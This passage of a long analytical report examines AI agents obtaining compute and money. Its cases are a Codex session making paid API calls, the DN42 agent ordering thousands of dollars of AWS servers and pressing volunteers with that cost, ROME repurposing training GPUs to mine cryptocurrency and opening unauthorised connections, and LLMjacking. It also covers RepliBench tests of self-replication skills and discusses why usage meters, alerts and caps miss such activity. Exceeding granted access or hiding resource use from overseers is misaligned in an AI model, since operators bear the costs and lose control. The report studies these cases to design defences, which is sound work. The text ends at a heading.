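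### Putting the limit on the key

The forum member who wrote about authority suggested that Codex should ask before it switches from a subscription to paid API use, and that each approval should cover a fixed amount for the task, because otherwise people would soon click through the question without reading it. dev112 liked the fixed amount but objected to where the question would appear. Codex had already stopped at its limit notice and asked. The charges came from programs that never go through that screen, so improving it would not stop them from using a key they can read.

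The developer now tells every session not to make paid calls and to stop when it reaches a limit. This instruction costs nothing and might well have prevented the incident, but nothing enforces it. Other people who replied recommended running agents under a separate user account on the computer, so that they cannot open the application's files.

The agreement here did not specify an amount. Giving the agent a separate key, with a budget enforced by the provider, would set one. At the day's average of 24 cents per request, a $50 budget would have run out after about 210 requests instead of 1,917, and the web application could have kept using its own key. The agent would still have to be prevented from reading the application's key and the Google key.

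## An agent that ordered $6,531 of cloud servers in a day

In May 2026, an agent with a key to its operator's AWS account ran up a reported bill of $6,531.30 in about 24 hours. Unlike the Codex session, this agent used an account its operator had provided for the task. The key was due to expire the following week, but no spending limit stopped the agent before then.

The agent's task was to index DN42, a network that hobbyists run to practise the technology behind the internet's main routes. Its operator went by JertLinc, and the agent posted as JertLinc3522. Lan Tian, a DN42 participant who neither ran the agent nor paid for it, documented the case in *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42* (2026).

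### The request and the plan

On 9 May the agent opened a request on DN42's code-hosting site, asking an administrator to register it because its instructions did not allow it to write code in repositories. It gave the expiry of its AWS key as the deadline. The volunteers told it to read the registration guide and closed the request. When it replied that it needed its operator's explicit permission to write code, they told it to ask. The operator agreed, according to *An AI Agent Burned $6,531 on AWS to Scan a Hobby Network* (2026), a blog post researched and drafted with AI.

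The agent therefore needed permission to write code in a repository, which costs almost nothing, but there is no sign that it needed permission to rent servers.

Indexing a network involves scanning it, which means contacting many addresses to see which machines and services respond. DN42's participants often do this. According to Lan Tian, they usually announce a scan on the mailing list, let others opt out and keep to a reasonable rate.

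Later that day the agent submitted a registration that proposed scanning a whole block of addresses every hour, at a combined 100 gigabits per second. According to InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails* (2026), it ordered five AWS m8g.12xlarge servers for this, each with 48 virtual processors and a 22.5-gigabit connection. It also ordered load balancers, which spread traffic across servers, and Lambda functions, small programs that AWS runs on demand. DN42 consists mostly of small rented servers, and by community estimates a single one at $5 a month could have done the scanning.

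The plan could not have worked, however much the agent spent. The block contains 2¹²⁰ addresses, or about 10³⁶. A participant called burble estimated that trying every address in one standard subnet would take on the order of a thousand years at 100 gigabits per second, and the block holds about 72 quadrillion subnets of that size. Participants' connections carried between 100 megabits and 1 gigabit per second, so one of the agent's servers could send over 22 times as much data as the fastest of those connections could receive.

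The agent rented the servers before anyone had accepted its registration. It then reminded the volunteers several times that the servers were "already provisioned and standing by, consuming credits with each passing hour". It gave this as a reason to hurry, although it could have stopped the charges by shutting the servers down while it waited.

### Copies of the same order

The operator later blamed the bill on repeated deployments of one CloudFormation template. CloudFormation is an AWS service that reads a template, a file listing servers and other resources, and creates them as a group called a stack. Applying an unchanged template to an existing stack adds nothing, but deploying it as a new stack creates a second full set of resources, and AWS charges for both sets.

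An agent can easily duplicate a stack by accident if a deployment fails, or seems to fail, and it tries again under a new name. InfoQ reports that the repeated deployments in this case duplicated the stack, but not what prompted them.

Meanwhile, according to Lan Tian, people in DN42's chat channel had an unspoken agreement to make the agent more expensive to run by wasting its tokens and AWS resources. Participants had it calculate how long its scan would take. Someone sent it to a website full of generated nonsense, which it recognised as such. When someone asked for a way to opt out of the scan, the agent ended up building a website about participants' "Network Color and Happiness Level". This campaign may have added to the AWS bill, although the operator does not mention it in their explanation.

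The operator learned of the spending from credit card charges, stopped the agent after about a day and wrote to the volunteers that the cost was too high. About an hour later, an email to DN42's mailing list included the amount of the bill and a request for donations in the cryptocurrency Ethereum. The volunteers refused. AWS later cut the bill by 71%, to $1,894.

The card charges came about three weeks before AWS's usual end-of-month charge. If the operator had not looked at the billing page and everything had kept running until 1 June at that day's average cost, the total would have been around $150,000. The key's expiry would have stopped the agent from ordering more servers but would not have shut down those already running.

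Logan Kelly, writing for Waxell, a company that sells control software for agents, notes that outsiders cannot easily check any of this. The registration request is behind a sign-in, and the public archive of the mailing list does not contain the email. Lan Tian's post gives the bill as $6,531.10 in one place. The operator was also asking for money, which is a reason to exaggerate, and one participant had suspected a scam from the agent's first message. But someone inventing a debt to collect donations would be unlikely to announce that AWS had cancelled most of it. The account of the agent's behaviour is fairly solid because many people watched it happen, but the size of the bill is less certain.

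### What five servers would have cost

The bill is far too large for the five servers in the plan. Holori's *AWS m8g.48xlarge Price* gives $8.617 an hour for the largest server in the same family, in one of AWS's US regions. According to AWS, the agent's type has exactly a quarter of that server's processors and memory. If the price scales with size, each of the agent's servers cost about $2.15 an hour, and five of them for a day cost

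$8.617 ÷ 4 × 5 × 24 ≈ $259.

This price is an estimate, but any error is unlikely to matter. Vantage's *m8gd.12xlarge* page lists a server of the same size with built-in disks at $2.77 an hour. At that price, the five servers would have cost $332 a day. Prices also vary by region, and the region is unknown. Even at double the estimated price, the servers would have cost $517, or 8% of the bill.

At the estimated price, that leaves about $6,270 for the extra copies and the other services. The number of servers needed to explain the bill depends on how much went on those services:

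| Servers running for 24 hours | Cost | Share of the bill |
|---|---|---|
| 5, as planned | $259 | 4% |
| 30 | $1,551 | 24% |
| 126 | $6,515 | almost 100% |

The figure of 30 comes from a participant who, while refusing the donation request, complained about agents "spinning up 30 aws servers". Thirty servers would be six copies of the plan, but the number may have been a figure of speech. Servers alone would account for the bill if about 25 copies, or 125 servers, had run all day. If the agent had instead added copies steadily over the day, each server would have run for 12 hours on average, and the agent would have needed about 250 servers.

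Even 126 servers have 6,048 virtual processors in total, and the account's quotas would have had to allow that many at once, which seems a lot for a hobbyist. More likely, load balancers, functions or data traffic made up a good part of the bill. If there were 30 servers, these other charges would have come to nearly $5,000.

At an assumed 9 cents per gigabyte, one of these servers sending data at full speed would run up $5,000 in traffic charges in about five and a half hours. But the operator was still asking the volunteers to accept the registration after stopping the agent, so the scan of DN42 that the agent ordered the servers for had probably never begun.

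### The agent's own meter

The leverage of the whole run depends on how much the agent spent on its own tokens. At an assumed $20, which allows for a day of long conversations, the leverage is $6,531.30 ÷ $20, or about 330. It would be about 1,300 at $5 and 65 at $100. AWS later reduced the bill, which lowered the operator's loss but not the value of what the agent had committed.

A single deployment has much higher leverage than the whole run because the agent used most of its tokens on talking rather than ordering servers. If deploying the template once cost five cents in tokens, running one copy of the five servers for a day would give a leverage of $259 ÷ $0.05, or about 5,200.

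At five cents per deployment, an agent with a cap of $1 could deploy the template 20 times, starting 100 servers that would cost about $5,200 a day in total. A real agent would spend some of the dollar on reading and conversation, so it would probably deploy fewer copies. The cap could have made the AWS bill smaller but would not have prevented it, because a cap on tokens does not limit spending on AWS. If the allowance had run out just after the first deployment, the five servers would have kept running at $259 a day. The people in the chat channel who were wasting the agent's tokens would only have made the allowance run out sooner.

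### Error or design

An agent can acquire resources deliberately, because it expects them to help with its task, or by mistake. The DN42 agent seems to have done both. It chose the five large servers deliberately, and InfoQ quotes its aim of scanning "at 20 Gbps with redundancy and fail-over capacity". No reported plan includes the extra copies, which account for most of the bill if the operator's explanation is right.

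The simplest explanation for the episode is incompetence. The agent picked hardware that could not do the job, for a network that could not have received the traffic. It also announced its servers in public and complained about their cost, which would be odd for a system trying to gather resources quietly. Its operator had given it a key for this task, so it did not have to get around any restriction to place the order.

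The first order fits Omohundro's and Bostrom's argument that resources are useful for almost any goal, so incompetence does not explain everything. The agent had a small task, decided that more computing power would help, and obtained it within hours. It was wrong about the benefit, but an agent that was right would have ordered the same way. The order is still only weak evidence that the agent was inclined to acquire resources, because it had permission to use the account and, as far as the published record shows, nobody had told it to be frugal.

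On either reading, the case counts against the idea that a bounded task keeps an agent's use of resources bounded. The index was due in a week and needed one cheap server. Extra compute would not have improved the result, but the agent judged that it would and ordered a lot of it. An agent's deliberate acquisitions depend on what it believes will help, and it can also acquire resources by mistake, without any belief about their benefit.

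The agent's first order and its accidental redeployment of a template also call for different improvements. Training a model not to seek resources might have discouraged the first order, but it would do little to prevent the accident, which better engineering skills would help with. The operator concluded that "next time a better agent is needed". A better agent would probably have rented one small server, but it would also be better at getting a hundred servers for a task where they would help.

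### Limits that would have refused the order

Limits on the AWS account would have worked regardless of why the agent placed the order. Tobias Schmidt, an AWS consultant quoted by InfoQ, recommends account rules that block expensive server types. Such a rule would have blocked the agent's first request for an m8g.12xlarge. It would not have limited the number of servers, so an agent could still run up a large bill by redeploying a template of small servers often enough.

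A quota limits the number of virtual processors an account can run at once. One copy of the plan needs five servers with 48 virtual processors each, or 240 in total. With a quota of 240, AWS would have allowed the first copy and refused the second, which would have held the cost of the servers to $259 a day. A quota of 32 would have blocked even one server of this type. But a quota on processors does not cover load balancers, functions or data traffic, so those would have needed separate limits.

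The operator could also have required the agent to submit its plan and the price for approval. Few people would knowingly pay $259 a day for a job that a $5-a-month server can do. But that approval would have covered five servers, and the agent could then have deployed the same template repeatedly. To prevent that, the approval has to apply to each deployment or to a fixed total.

An alert when a server starts is only an advisory limit, so someone has to be watching for it, but it can arrive sooner than a billing alert. According to InfoQ, AWS's activity log records a request to start a server within minutes, while the cost can take a day to appear in the billing data. The day's spending averaged $272 an hour, so an operator who reacted within 15 minutes would have lost about $68 at that rate. Kelly notes that nobody knows whether the operator had set up any alerts, so the case does not show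 that AWS's alerts failed.

After stopping the agent, the operator promised to start a smaller one with "only a restricted aws key for peering" and a scanning limit of 100 megabits per second. (Peering is the connection between two participants' networks.) AWS would refuse a repeat of the order if the key could not start servers. The scanning limit would work only if something outside the agent enforced it, and it would restrict traffic, not the number of servers. There is no record that the operator put either restriction in place. DN42's participants banned the agent and adopted a rule that only real people can take part.

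## ROME: allocated GPUs turned to mining cryptocurrency

The Codex session and the DN42 agent both obtained extra compute by charging an account. An agent can also make money with compute that its developers have already allocated, and a compute cap does not count that money. *Let It Flow* (2025), a technical paper from a team affiliated with the Chinese technology company Alibaba, reports such a case. The paper describes software for building AI agents and a coding agent called ROME. During training, the team found that some of its GPUs were mining cryptocurrency and traced the activity to an agent's own actions.

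Almost everything known about the case comes from two paragraphs of that paper, which is dated 31 December 2025. Press accounts have since added a motive, an ending and a further break-in that are not in those paragraphs.

### Alerts from the training servers

The team was training its agent by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks, a program scores each attempt, and training makes the actions in high-scoring attempts more likely. The agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to keep its commands from affecting other systems.

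Early one morning, Alibaba Cloud's firewall reported a burst of traffic from the training servers that violated its security rules. Some of the traffic looked like attempts to reach internal systems, and some like cryptocurrency mining. The team first suspected a badly configured network rule or an intruder.

But the violations kept recurring at irregular times across several training runs. The team compared the alert times with its training records and found that the suspicious traffic consistently coincided with attempts in which the agent was using tools and running code. The logs showed that the agent had started the tool calls and code that led to the traffic. The task prompts contained no instructions to do this, and the tasks did not require it. The agent also opened an unauthorised connection to an outside computer.

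The team reports the "unauthorized repurposing of provisioned GPU capacity", which took compute away from training and raised costs. It does not say which currency the agent mined, how much, for how long, on how many GPUs or in how many attempts. The team pooled its logs for a statistical analysis of unsafe behaviour, but the safety section gives only the categories, without counts or logs. Semafor's *Chinese AI agent attempts unauthorized crypto mining* (2026) adds that ROME "was stopped", but the team does not explain what ended the mining.

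### How mining turns computing time into money

A network of computers, rather than a bank, keeps the record of who owns a cryptocurrency. In currencies that use mining, these computers compete to add the next batch of transactions, and the winner receives new coins. To win, a computer has to find a number that, when combined with the batch and put through a fixed formula, gives a result below a threshold. Nobody knows a better method than guessing, so a computer's chance of winning depends on how many guesses it makes.

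Live Science's *An experimental AI agent broke out of its testing environment* notes that mining relies on the parallel processing in GPUs, which can make many guesses at once. Small miners usually pool their guesses and share the rewards, so their income is roughly

expected income = share of all guesses × value of the coins paid out.

A miner doesn't need customers or a bank account. The coins go to an address, which anyone can create without showing identification.

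For an agent with a compute cap, coins have two advantages over GPU time. An unused GPU-hour expires with the hour, while coins remain after the run ends and the cap resets. Coins can also buy outside resources that the cap does not cover, such as a server at another company, although nothing in the team's account suggests that the agent held or spent any. In July 2026, by contrast, OpenAI agents under test used accounts on outside services, as Lemieux and Abouzeid recount in *Deviant Machines* (2026).

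Mining normally loses money for anyone who pays for the GPUs. AWS rents an eight-GPU server for $113.93 an hour, or about $14.24 per GPU-hour. If mining earned 10 cents per GPU-hour, the leverage would be $0.10 ÷ $14.24, or about 0.007, compared with an estimated 5,200 for a single deployment in the DN42 case. The 10 cents is an assumption, but leverage from mining should normally stay below 1. If mining earned more than the rent, people would rent GPUs to mine, and each miner's share of the coins would shrink until the profit disappeared.

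The compute cap limits how much an agent can earn this way. With B GPU-hours and earnings of r dollars per GPU-hour, it can make at most r × B dollars. A training job that runs on 1,000 GPUs for 30 days uses 720,000 GPU-hours. An agent that diverted 1% of them, or 7,200 GPU-hours, would earn $720 at the assumed rate. That would rent the eight-GPU server for a little over six hours, or about 50 GPU-hours.

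An agent that needs more compute for its task would therefore do better to use what it has on the task than to mine with it. Mining makes more sense with spare compute, so a generous allowance may not remove an agent's reason to acquire resources. In the earlier example, an agent with 30 files to process and an allowance of 40 units has 10 units its task doesn't need. It could mine with them without lowering its score.

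### Why a usage meter would have looked normal

Suppose a team reserves eight GPUs for 24 hours. Its meter records 8 × 24 = 192 GPU-hours whether training uses all of them or a miner takes a fifth.

Mining slows the training down. If a fraction f of the capacity goes to mining, a job that should take T hours takes T ÷ (1 − f). With a fifth diverted, a 24-hour job takes 30 hours. Mining can therefore raise a team's costs even on GPUs it has already paid for, because the team has to keep them for longer. If a cap stopped the job at 192 GPU-hours, a fifth of the training would be missing, and the team might well conclude that the cap had been too low.

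GPU utilization metrics would not help much either, since mining also keeps the GPUs busy. The team's sandbox software can report how much each sandbox uses, but someone has to know how much the task should use to spot a problem in those figures. The team says its first warning came from security monitoring, not from the training curves. It then checked its other records to find out where the traffic had come from.

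It is also unclear whose allocation the agent used. The GPUs may have been part of its sandbox, or they may have been running the training job around it. If they were running the training job, a meter on the sandbox alone would have missed the mining, even though the GPUs were within the team's overall allocation. The team doesn't explain how a sandboxed agent had access to the GPUs.

The firewall could detect the mining because a miner has to exchange messages with other computers to receive work and send back results. These messages are small but follow recognisable patterns. Security companies look for them because intruders often mine on servers they have broken into, where somebody else pays for the electricity and chips. The team was lucky that the agent picked a use of stolen GPU time that firewalls were already set up to detect.

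Records of the agent's tool calls would have been less reliable. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026), which discusses how to check agents' actions against promised limits, uses ROME as an example. Checking the targets that the agent's tools recorded would miss GPU use unless the agent had invoked it through a tool call. Codex's log similarly missed the scripts' API calls.

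The alerts seem to have worked as an advisory limit. The team learned of the traffic from them, but the violations continued in later runs, and the team doesn't report whether the firewall blocked any. An enforced limit would have refused every connection except those to approved destinations. A miner that can't send back its results earns nothing, though it can still waste GPU time.

### Side effect, strategy or malware

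The team calls the agent's behaviours "instrumental side effects of autonomous tool use under RL optimization". The phrase is odd because an instrumental action, in Bostrom's sense, is a step towards some other goal, while a side effect doesn't have to serve any goal. The team does not clarify which it means, and it quotes nothing from the agent's reasoning.

The Block's *Alibaba-linked AI agent hijacked GPUs for unauthorized crypto mining, researchers say* (2026) adopts the first meaning, reporting that the agent apparently decided more compute and money would help it complete its tasks. The team never wrote this, and the exchange rate makes mining a strange way to get compute. An agent could still have believed the plan would work, just as the DN42 agent believed it needed five large servers. To show that this agent did, the team would have to publish what it wrote before it started mining.

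The second meaning better fits how reinforcement learning works. If an attempt passes its tests, training can reinforce everything the agent did, including steps that contributed nothing. Mining doesn't lower the agent's score unless the score includes a penalty for wasted GPU time. This could explain why the behaviour persisted, but not how it began, because an agent is unlikely to set up a miner through random actions. Live Science suggests that ROME's training data may have included material about mining, which is plausible because the team collected code from about a million software repositories.

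The paper leaves some doubt about which model did the mining. The two paragraphs on the incident refer to "the agent" and never name ROME. They appear in the part of the paper about collecting training data, and begin with the team generating recorded attempts at tasks. Elsewhere in the paper, the team says it generated such recordings with several models, including Anthropic's Claude and a large version of Alibaba's Qwen. But the two paragraphs also mention reinforcement learning records, which suggests a model in training. If one of the ready-made models did the mining, the team's own training cannot have caused it.

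A more mundane possibility is that the agent installed a software package with a miner hidden inside. The logs would still match the team's description, because the agent would have run a command and mining traffic would have followed. The agent would have been careless but would not have tried to acquire anything. The team was aware of this kind of danger, since its later safety scenarios included malicious files and vulnerable packages.

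Someone could also have planted an instruction in a file that the agent read (prompt injection). heise online's *AI agent secretly mines cryptocurrency during training* reports that the researchers rule this out. But they wrote only that the behaviour arose without explicit instruction and that the prompts had not requested mining. They do not describe checking the other text that reached the agent.

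The theory that an employee or intruder was mining on the servers fits the evidence less well, because the traffic coincided with the agent's tool use over several runs. The team also seems unlikely to have made up the story, since it would probably not have put a publicity stunt deep inside a paper about training software. According to The Block, the passage attracted wide attention only in March 2026, after Alexander Long, the head of the AI company Pluralis, posted it on X.

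If the team reported its logs accurately, the agent's commands probably started the mining. The evidence for a motive is much weaker, because the published details fit an agent that was trying to make money about as well as one that installed the wrong package.

### What happened after the report

Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* reports that the researchers responded with tighter restrictions and better training. The paper's safety section describes only the training. The team built tasks containing security traps, along with example solutions that avoided them, and used these examples in later training. This may make the agent less likely to mine cryptocurrency, but it would still be able to. The section reports no test of whether the mining stopped.

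The team and Alibaba did not immediately respond to Axios's request for comment, and The Block received no reply from them or from the lead author, Weixun Wang. There seems to be no later statement from the team about the mining, and no published outside examination of the logs.

Some pages that appear to confirm the incident only repeat news coverage. OECD's *Alibaba AI Agent ROME Engages in Unauthorized Crypto Mining and Network Tunneling* (2026) is an entry in a public database of AI incidents, with a summary written by AI. Its explanation of why the case counts as an incident starts with an unrelated wrongful-death lawsuit over a chatbot, which Axios had mentioned in its story about ROME.

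grith's *Alibaba's AI Agent Hijacked GPUs and Dug Reverse SSH Tunnels*, a blog post by a company about to launch a security product for coding agents, claims that the agent also got into cloud billing accounts to authorise more expensive compute. If true, this would be a much more serious case, because the agent would have gone beyond the GPUs it already had and bought new ones. The team's account of the incident mentions nothing of the kind.

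The address the mining program used for its earnings could settle much of the argument about motive, and the team may still have it in the logs. An address known from earlier malware would suggest that a malicious package was responsible. If the agent copied the address from a tutorial, the coins would have gone to a stranger. If the agent created the address itself and kept the key, the mining would be hard to explain as an accident.

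## Stolen AI keys: how fast a credential becomes compute

Criminals have been stealing access to paid AI models since at least 2024, leaving the account holders with the bill. These thefts show how quickly someone with a valid credential can turn it into compute, and an agent with the same credential would face the same billing system. Because the thieves are people, their crimes are not evidence of what an agent would choose to do.

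Security researchers call the use of stolen AI keys LLMjacking. The most detailed findings are in *The Rise of LLMJacking*, which Google Threat Intelligence Group published on 2 November 2026 with Mandiant, Google's incident-response business. Mandiant had investigated several cases that year at financial, retail, technology and transport companies. Fraudulent charges exceeded $100,000 in a single day in some incidents, and the total reached $1 million at some organisations before the intruders lost access, according to the report's main result as quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m*.

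According to Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills of up to*, someone supplying stolen keys to a resale service called Jet Night made more than 500,000 model calls in under eight hours. The victim's token costs came to nearly $1 million.

### Dollars per hour

If all of those charges fell within the eight hours, the victim was losing about $125,000 an hour, at 17 calls a second and $2 a call. Two dollars is a lot for one call, given that the Codex session's API requests averaged 24 cents. Long inputs to an expensive model could cost that much, but the bill may also include calls from outside the eight hours. At 24 cents each, 500,000 calls would cost $120,000, or $15,000 an hour over eight hours.

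A much smaller victim has given more detail. Tom's Hardware's *Gemini API key thief racks up $82,314 in charges* describes a Mexican software firm with three developers that normally spent $180 a month on Google's Gemini models. In February 2026, a thief ran up $82,314.44 on its account in 48 hours. The firm's spending rose from about 25 cents an hour to $1,715 an hour, nearly 6,900 times its normal rate. Tech Newsday's *API key breach triggers $82K Gemini bill for developer team* (2026) reports a roughly 455-fold increase because it compares the two days' charges with a whole month's spending.

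Rates like these are not new. MSSP Alert, reporting on 2024 research by the security company Sysdig, mentions a victim who owed $30,000 after three hours. In September 2024, Sysdig's *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking* put the potential cost at more than $100,000 a day, and two years later Mandiant had seen costs that high in practice.

Few victims say exactly when they noticed. A relative of the owners of a small Brazilian tyre shop did so in *Unrestricted API key + AI Studio silently enabled Gemini*, posted on Google's developer forum after a $14,000 bill in June 2026. An automated alert about suspicious activity arrived two hours after the attack, and the billing data took ten hours to appear. The table applies these two delays to the rates in the other cases.

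| Case | Charges | Average per hour | Spent in 2 hours | Spent in 10 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mexican firm, 2026 | $82,314 in 48 hours | $1,715 | $3,430 | $17,150 |
| Mandiant's one-day figure, 2026 | $100,000 in 24 hours | $4,167 | $8,333 | $41,667 |
| Sysdig's case, 2024 | $30,000 in 3 hours | $10,000 | $20,000 | $100,000 |
| Jet Night, assuming 24 cents a call | $120,000 in 8 hours | $15,000 | $30,000 | $150,000 |
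| Jet Night, assuming the whole bill | $1 million in 8 hours | $125,000 | $250,000 | $1.25 million |

Even the lowest of these rates is about six times the DN42 agent's average of $272 an hour. If a warning had arrived after two hours, the Mexican firm would already have lost as much as it normally spends in 19 months. If billing data took ten hours to arrive, a victim at either Jet Night rate would have seen it only after the eight hours of calls had ended.

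Averages also hide short bursts. *Attackers are hijacking company AI, using stolen access to run up bills* (Shivam, 2026) describes a case from the security company CrowdStrike where an intruder sent nearly 200,000 requests in two minutes, or about 1,700 a second. CrowdStrike doesn't give the cost. Some requests only checked whether the service was working, so multiplying the total by 24 cents would overstate it.

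The companies that publish these cases also sell protection against them, and incident responders mostly see attacks that did serious damage. The figures are therefore poor evidence about the typical theft, but better evidence of how much spending an account can allow.

### Before the first call

Thieves can start using stolen cloud keys within minutes. GBHackers (2025) reports that the security company Entro Labs deliberately exposed working cloud keys in public places as an experiment. Strangers began exploring what the keys could do after 17 minutes on average, and after nine in the fastest case. Unit 42, the threat research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, has seen criminals connect stolen credentials to a resale service within minutes. Charges reached nearly $1 million before anyone discovered and contained the theft.

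A company can be a victim even if it does not use AI. In several of Mandiant's cases, the company's AI services were off until the intruders turned them on. An account's past bills therefore do not limit how much someone can spend with a stolen key. An operator who gives an agent a cloud key for storing files may also have enabled it to start a service that the company has never paid for.

A key can gain permissions after someone issues it. Google used the same type of key to identify projects publicly and to control access to sensitive services, according to Truffle Security, which researches leaked credentials. The tyre shop's relative says that Google's AI Studio expanded an existing key's permissions without clear consent. Someone who checked that key when it was new would have had no reason to think it could be used to spend thousands of dollars.

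### Why it can grow faster than mining

Google contrasts the gradual drain of illicit cryptocurrency mining with AI charges that jump "in a matter of hours".

An intruder mining cryptocurrency would have to start about 130 of AWS's eight-GPU servers, at $113.93 an hour each, to spend $15,000 an hour, and about 1,100 to spend $125,000 an hour. The provider has to have that many free, and the account's quota has to allow them. An intruder calling a model uses machines that the provider is already running for all its customers, so the bill can rise as fast as the requests arrive, up to the account's rate limit.

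The requests arrive quickly because resellers have customers. Jet Night offered unlimited use for about $60 a month, compared with $100 to $250 for a similar legitimate subscription. Customers who pay a flat fee have no reason to limit their use, and thousands of them can send requests at once. The victim's loss can be far larger than the criminal's income. Jet Night would have had to sell almost 17,000 monthly subscriptions to take in $1 million.

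Other resellers keep more of the value. Techzine mentions an operation that sold access at 40 to 60 percent below the retail price, which would bring in 40 to 60 cents per dollar of stolen use. Mining, at the rate assumed in the ROME case, would bring in less than one cent per dollar of GPU rental. A miner therefore has to go unnoticed for a long time to earn much, while a reseller can earn a lot from a key that works for only an afternoon.

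Intruders can still get servers. ITmedia's *LLM乗っ取りでサイバー攻撃者がコスト節約 知財流出の危険性も高まる「LLMジャッキング」の深刻度* recounts an earlier Google report in which an intruder used the victim's account to request a larger GPU quota, then ran several large machines at the victim's expense. A quota is a weak limit on a stolen credential if that credential can also be used to raise it.

### What stopped the spending

In most of these cases, the use ended when the victim revoked the credentials. The Mexican firm deleted the stolen key and disabled Gemini on its account. Jet Night announced several outages to its customers, which Google thinks probably happened because victims discovered the break-ins and revoked their keys.

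Revoking a stolen key stops the charges for model calls, because each call is a separate purchase, but servers already running continue to add charges. The intruder may also have created more keys. Blackpanda, a security company, reports that in June 2026 staff at a client in Singapore found keys, service accounts and a large virtual machine that nobody had requested. They revoked all the credentials that morning and also stopped the machine. The machine was large enough to stand out on a billing report, but a few hours of model calls might not have stood out.

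A victim's bill can keep rising after they pause the service. Tom's Hardware quotes a user in Japan whose bill went from $44,000 to $128,000 after doing so. The billing data may have been late, or some of the use may have continued. If the data was late, the user had already lost nearly three times what the billing page showed when they paused.

CrowdStrike's case is the clearest example of an enforced limit: throttling, a form of rate limit, held back further activity after two minutes. Throttling slows spending but does not cap the total. An account throttled to ten requests a second at 24 cents each could still spend $8,640 an hour. Throttling each identity separately is even weaker. TechRadar's *Hackers are using 'LLMjacking attacks' to hijack company AI usage* quotes Google on an intruder who avoided rate limits by repeatedly creating and deleting service accounts. Giving every new helper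 agent a fresh allowance creates the same problem.

Help Net Security also describes a reseller that drained a company's quotas to serve its own customers, but does not report whether the use stopped when the quotas ran out. These accounts report less action by providers. Google sent the tyre shop an automated alert, but the family had to stop the use themselves, and Google did not fully enforce restrictions on that kind of key until nine days later. Google Cloud has since introduced spend caps.

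The Mexican firm may never have got its money back. A Google representative cited the company's shared responsibility model, under which customers must protect their own keys. On 5 March, Tech Newsday reported that Google had not adjusted the bill, and there seems to be no later public account of the outcome. But Tom's Hardware reports that another customer's $18,000 bill seems to have been waived, and a participant in *Stuck for 60 days with $19,000 bill due to Gemini privilege escalation* says Google approved an adjustment of $19,522.33 after almost three months. Unit 42's statement that victims have "very little recourse" therefore looks too pessimistic, at least for Google's customers. When a bill is refunded, the provider bears the loss, because it has already supplied the compute.

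### From criminals to agents

The billing system would accept a valid key from an agent just as it does from a thief, and a single request rarely looks suspicious. Using a stolen key also takes little skill. Truffle Security writes that the attacks on Gemini accounts "required no sophistication", and sending 17 requests a second takes only ordinary programming. An agent that already has a key, or can read one in a project folder as the Codex session did, does not have to steal one.

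But an agent may not have enough work to spend a million dollars on. The Codex session sent 1,917 requests because it had a finite set of images and videos. At its average cost per request, spending $1 million would take about 4.2 million requests. Jet Night had customers to supply that kind of demand, but an agent working alone on an ordinary task does not.

A malfunctioning agent would usually spend more slowly too. An agent stuck repeating a 24-cent call that takes ten seconds would make 360 calls an hour and spend about $86. Reaching $15,000 an hour would require about 174 such loops running at once. A program that processes a large batch in parallel could do that, as could an agent that keeps starting helpers, so the criminals' rates are most relevant to these cases.

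Many of Mandiant's intruders also gained further permissions, switched on services and created accounts to keep their access. An agent with a narrowly restricted key would need similar skills to spend as much. Some of this work no longer needs a person at every step. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) reports on a criminal's AI agents that did their own troubleshooting, but the criminal had built the system and given it instructions.

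The difference in motive is harder to assess. Thieves want income and do not care about the victim's bill. An agent working for the account holder has no reason to resell access, and a well-trained one might stop to ask about the cost. But an agent that ignores cost because its instructions don't mention it could also run up a large bill if its task is big enough.

Unit 42 recommends replacing long-lived keys with credentials that expire quickly. This would also help with agents, because the credentials expire whether or not anyone notices the spending. But at the lower Jet Night rate, an agent could still spend $15,000 with a one-hour credential, which is 1,500 times a $10 allowance for its own tokens.

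## Tests of whether models can obtain compute and money

To test whether a model can obtain compute or money by itself, researchers tell it to try, then score how far it gets. In 2025, the best models were good at renting machines but failed when they had to prove their identity. The published scores include little information about how much of its own allowance a model needs for this, so they are a better measure of whether it can obtain resources than of how much it gains relative to what it uses.

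### The resource tasks in RepliBench

The UK AI Security Institute's *RepliBench*, published in April 2025, uses 20 task families to test the skills a model would need to copy itself across the internet. The Institute groups these skills into four areas: obtaining the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), installing copies on new machines, keeping access to those machines, and obtaining the money or compute to run the copies. Only the last area is about resources, and those skills also matter for an agent that never tries to copy itself.

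In one resource task, the model has to sign up for an AWS account, which includes verifying an email address and a phone number. In other tasks, it has to rent a machine of a suitable size, send a cryptocurrency payment, or persuade simulated people to hand over money. Another task requires the model to get a made-up person through a simple version of the "know your customer" identity checks that banks use. The Institute ran all the tasks in a sandbox and, where it could, simulated outside services such as cloud companies and payment processors.

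The seven leading models tested were strong at navigating cloud companies' websites, choosing and starting machines, and handling cryptocurrency. They had some success at persuading people to give them money, but failed the identity check completely.

The best model had a more than 50% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts on 15 of the 20 task families. It passed that threshold on nine families when the Institute counted only the hardest version of each task. Both totals cover all four areas, and the Institute's summary doesn't include percentages for the individual resource tasks.

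### What ten attempts hide

Ten attempts make for a lenient test. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then

chance of at least one success in k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

With k = 10, this chance reaches 50% when p is about 6.7%. A model could therefore meet the standard while failing about 14 of every 15 attempts.

A cap limits how many attempts an agent gets. Suppose each attempt to rent a server costs $0.40 in tokens. The table compares an agent that just meets the 50% standard with a hypothetical one that succeeds 60% of the time.

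| Cap | Attempts | Chance of success at p = 6.7% | Chance of success at p = 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.40 | 1 | 6.7% | 60% |
| $1 | 2 | 13% | 84% |
| $4 | 10 | 50% | over 99.9% |
| $10 | 25 | 82% | almost 100% |

A tight cap usually stops an unreliable agent, because the agent runs out of money before it succeeds, but it does much less to stop a reliable one. So a cap that has kept an agent from getting outside compute may fail when the operator switches to a better model, even if the cap and the price of tokens stay the same.

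Real attempts are also unlikely to be independent. A cloud company might block a customer after two suspicious applications, and later attempts would then fail. But an agent that can read its earlier error messages may do better on the second try.

### From under 5% to over 60%

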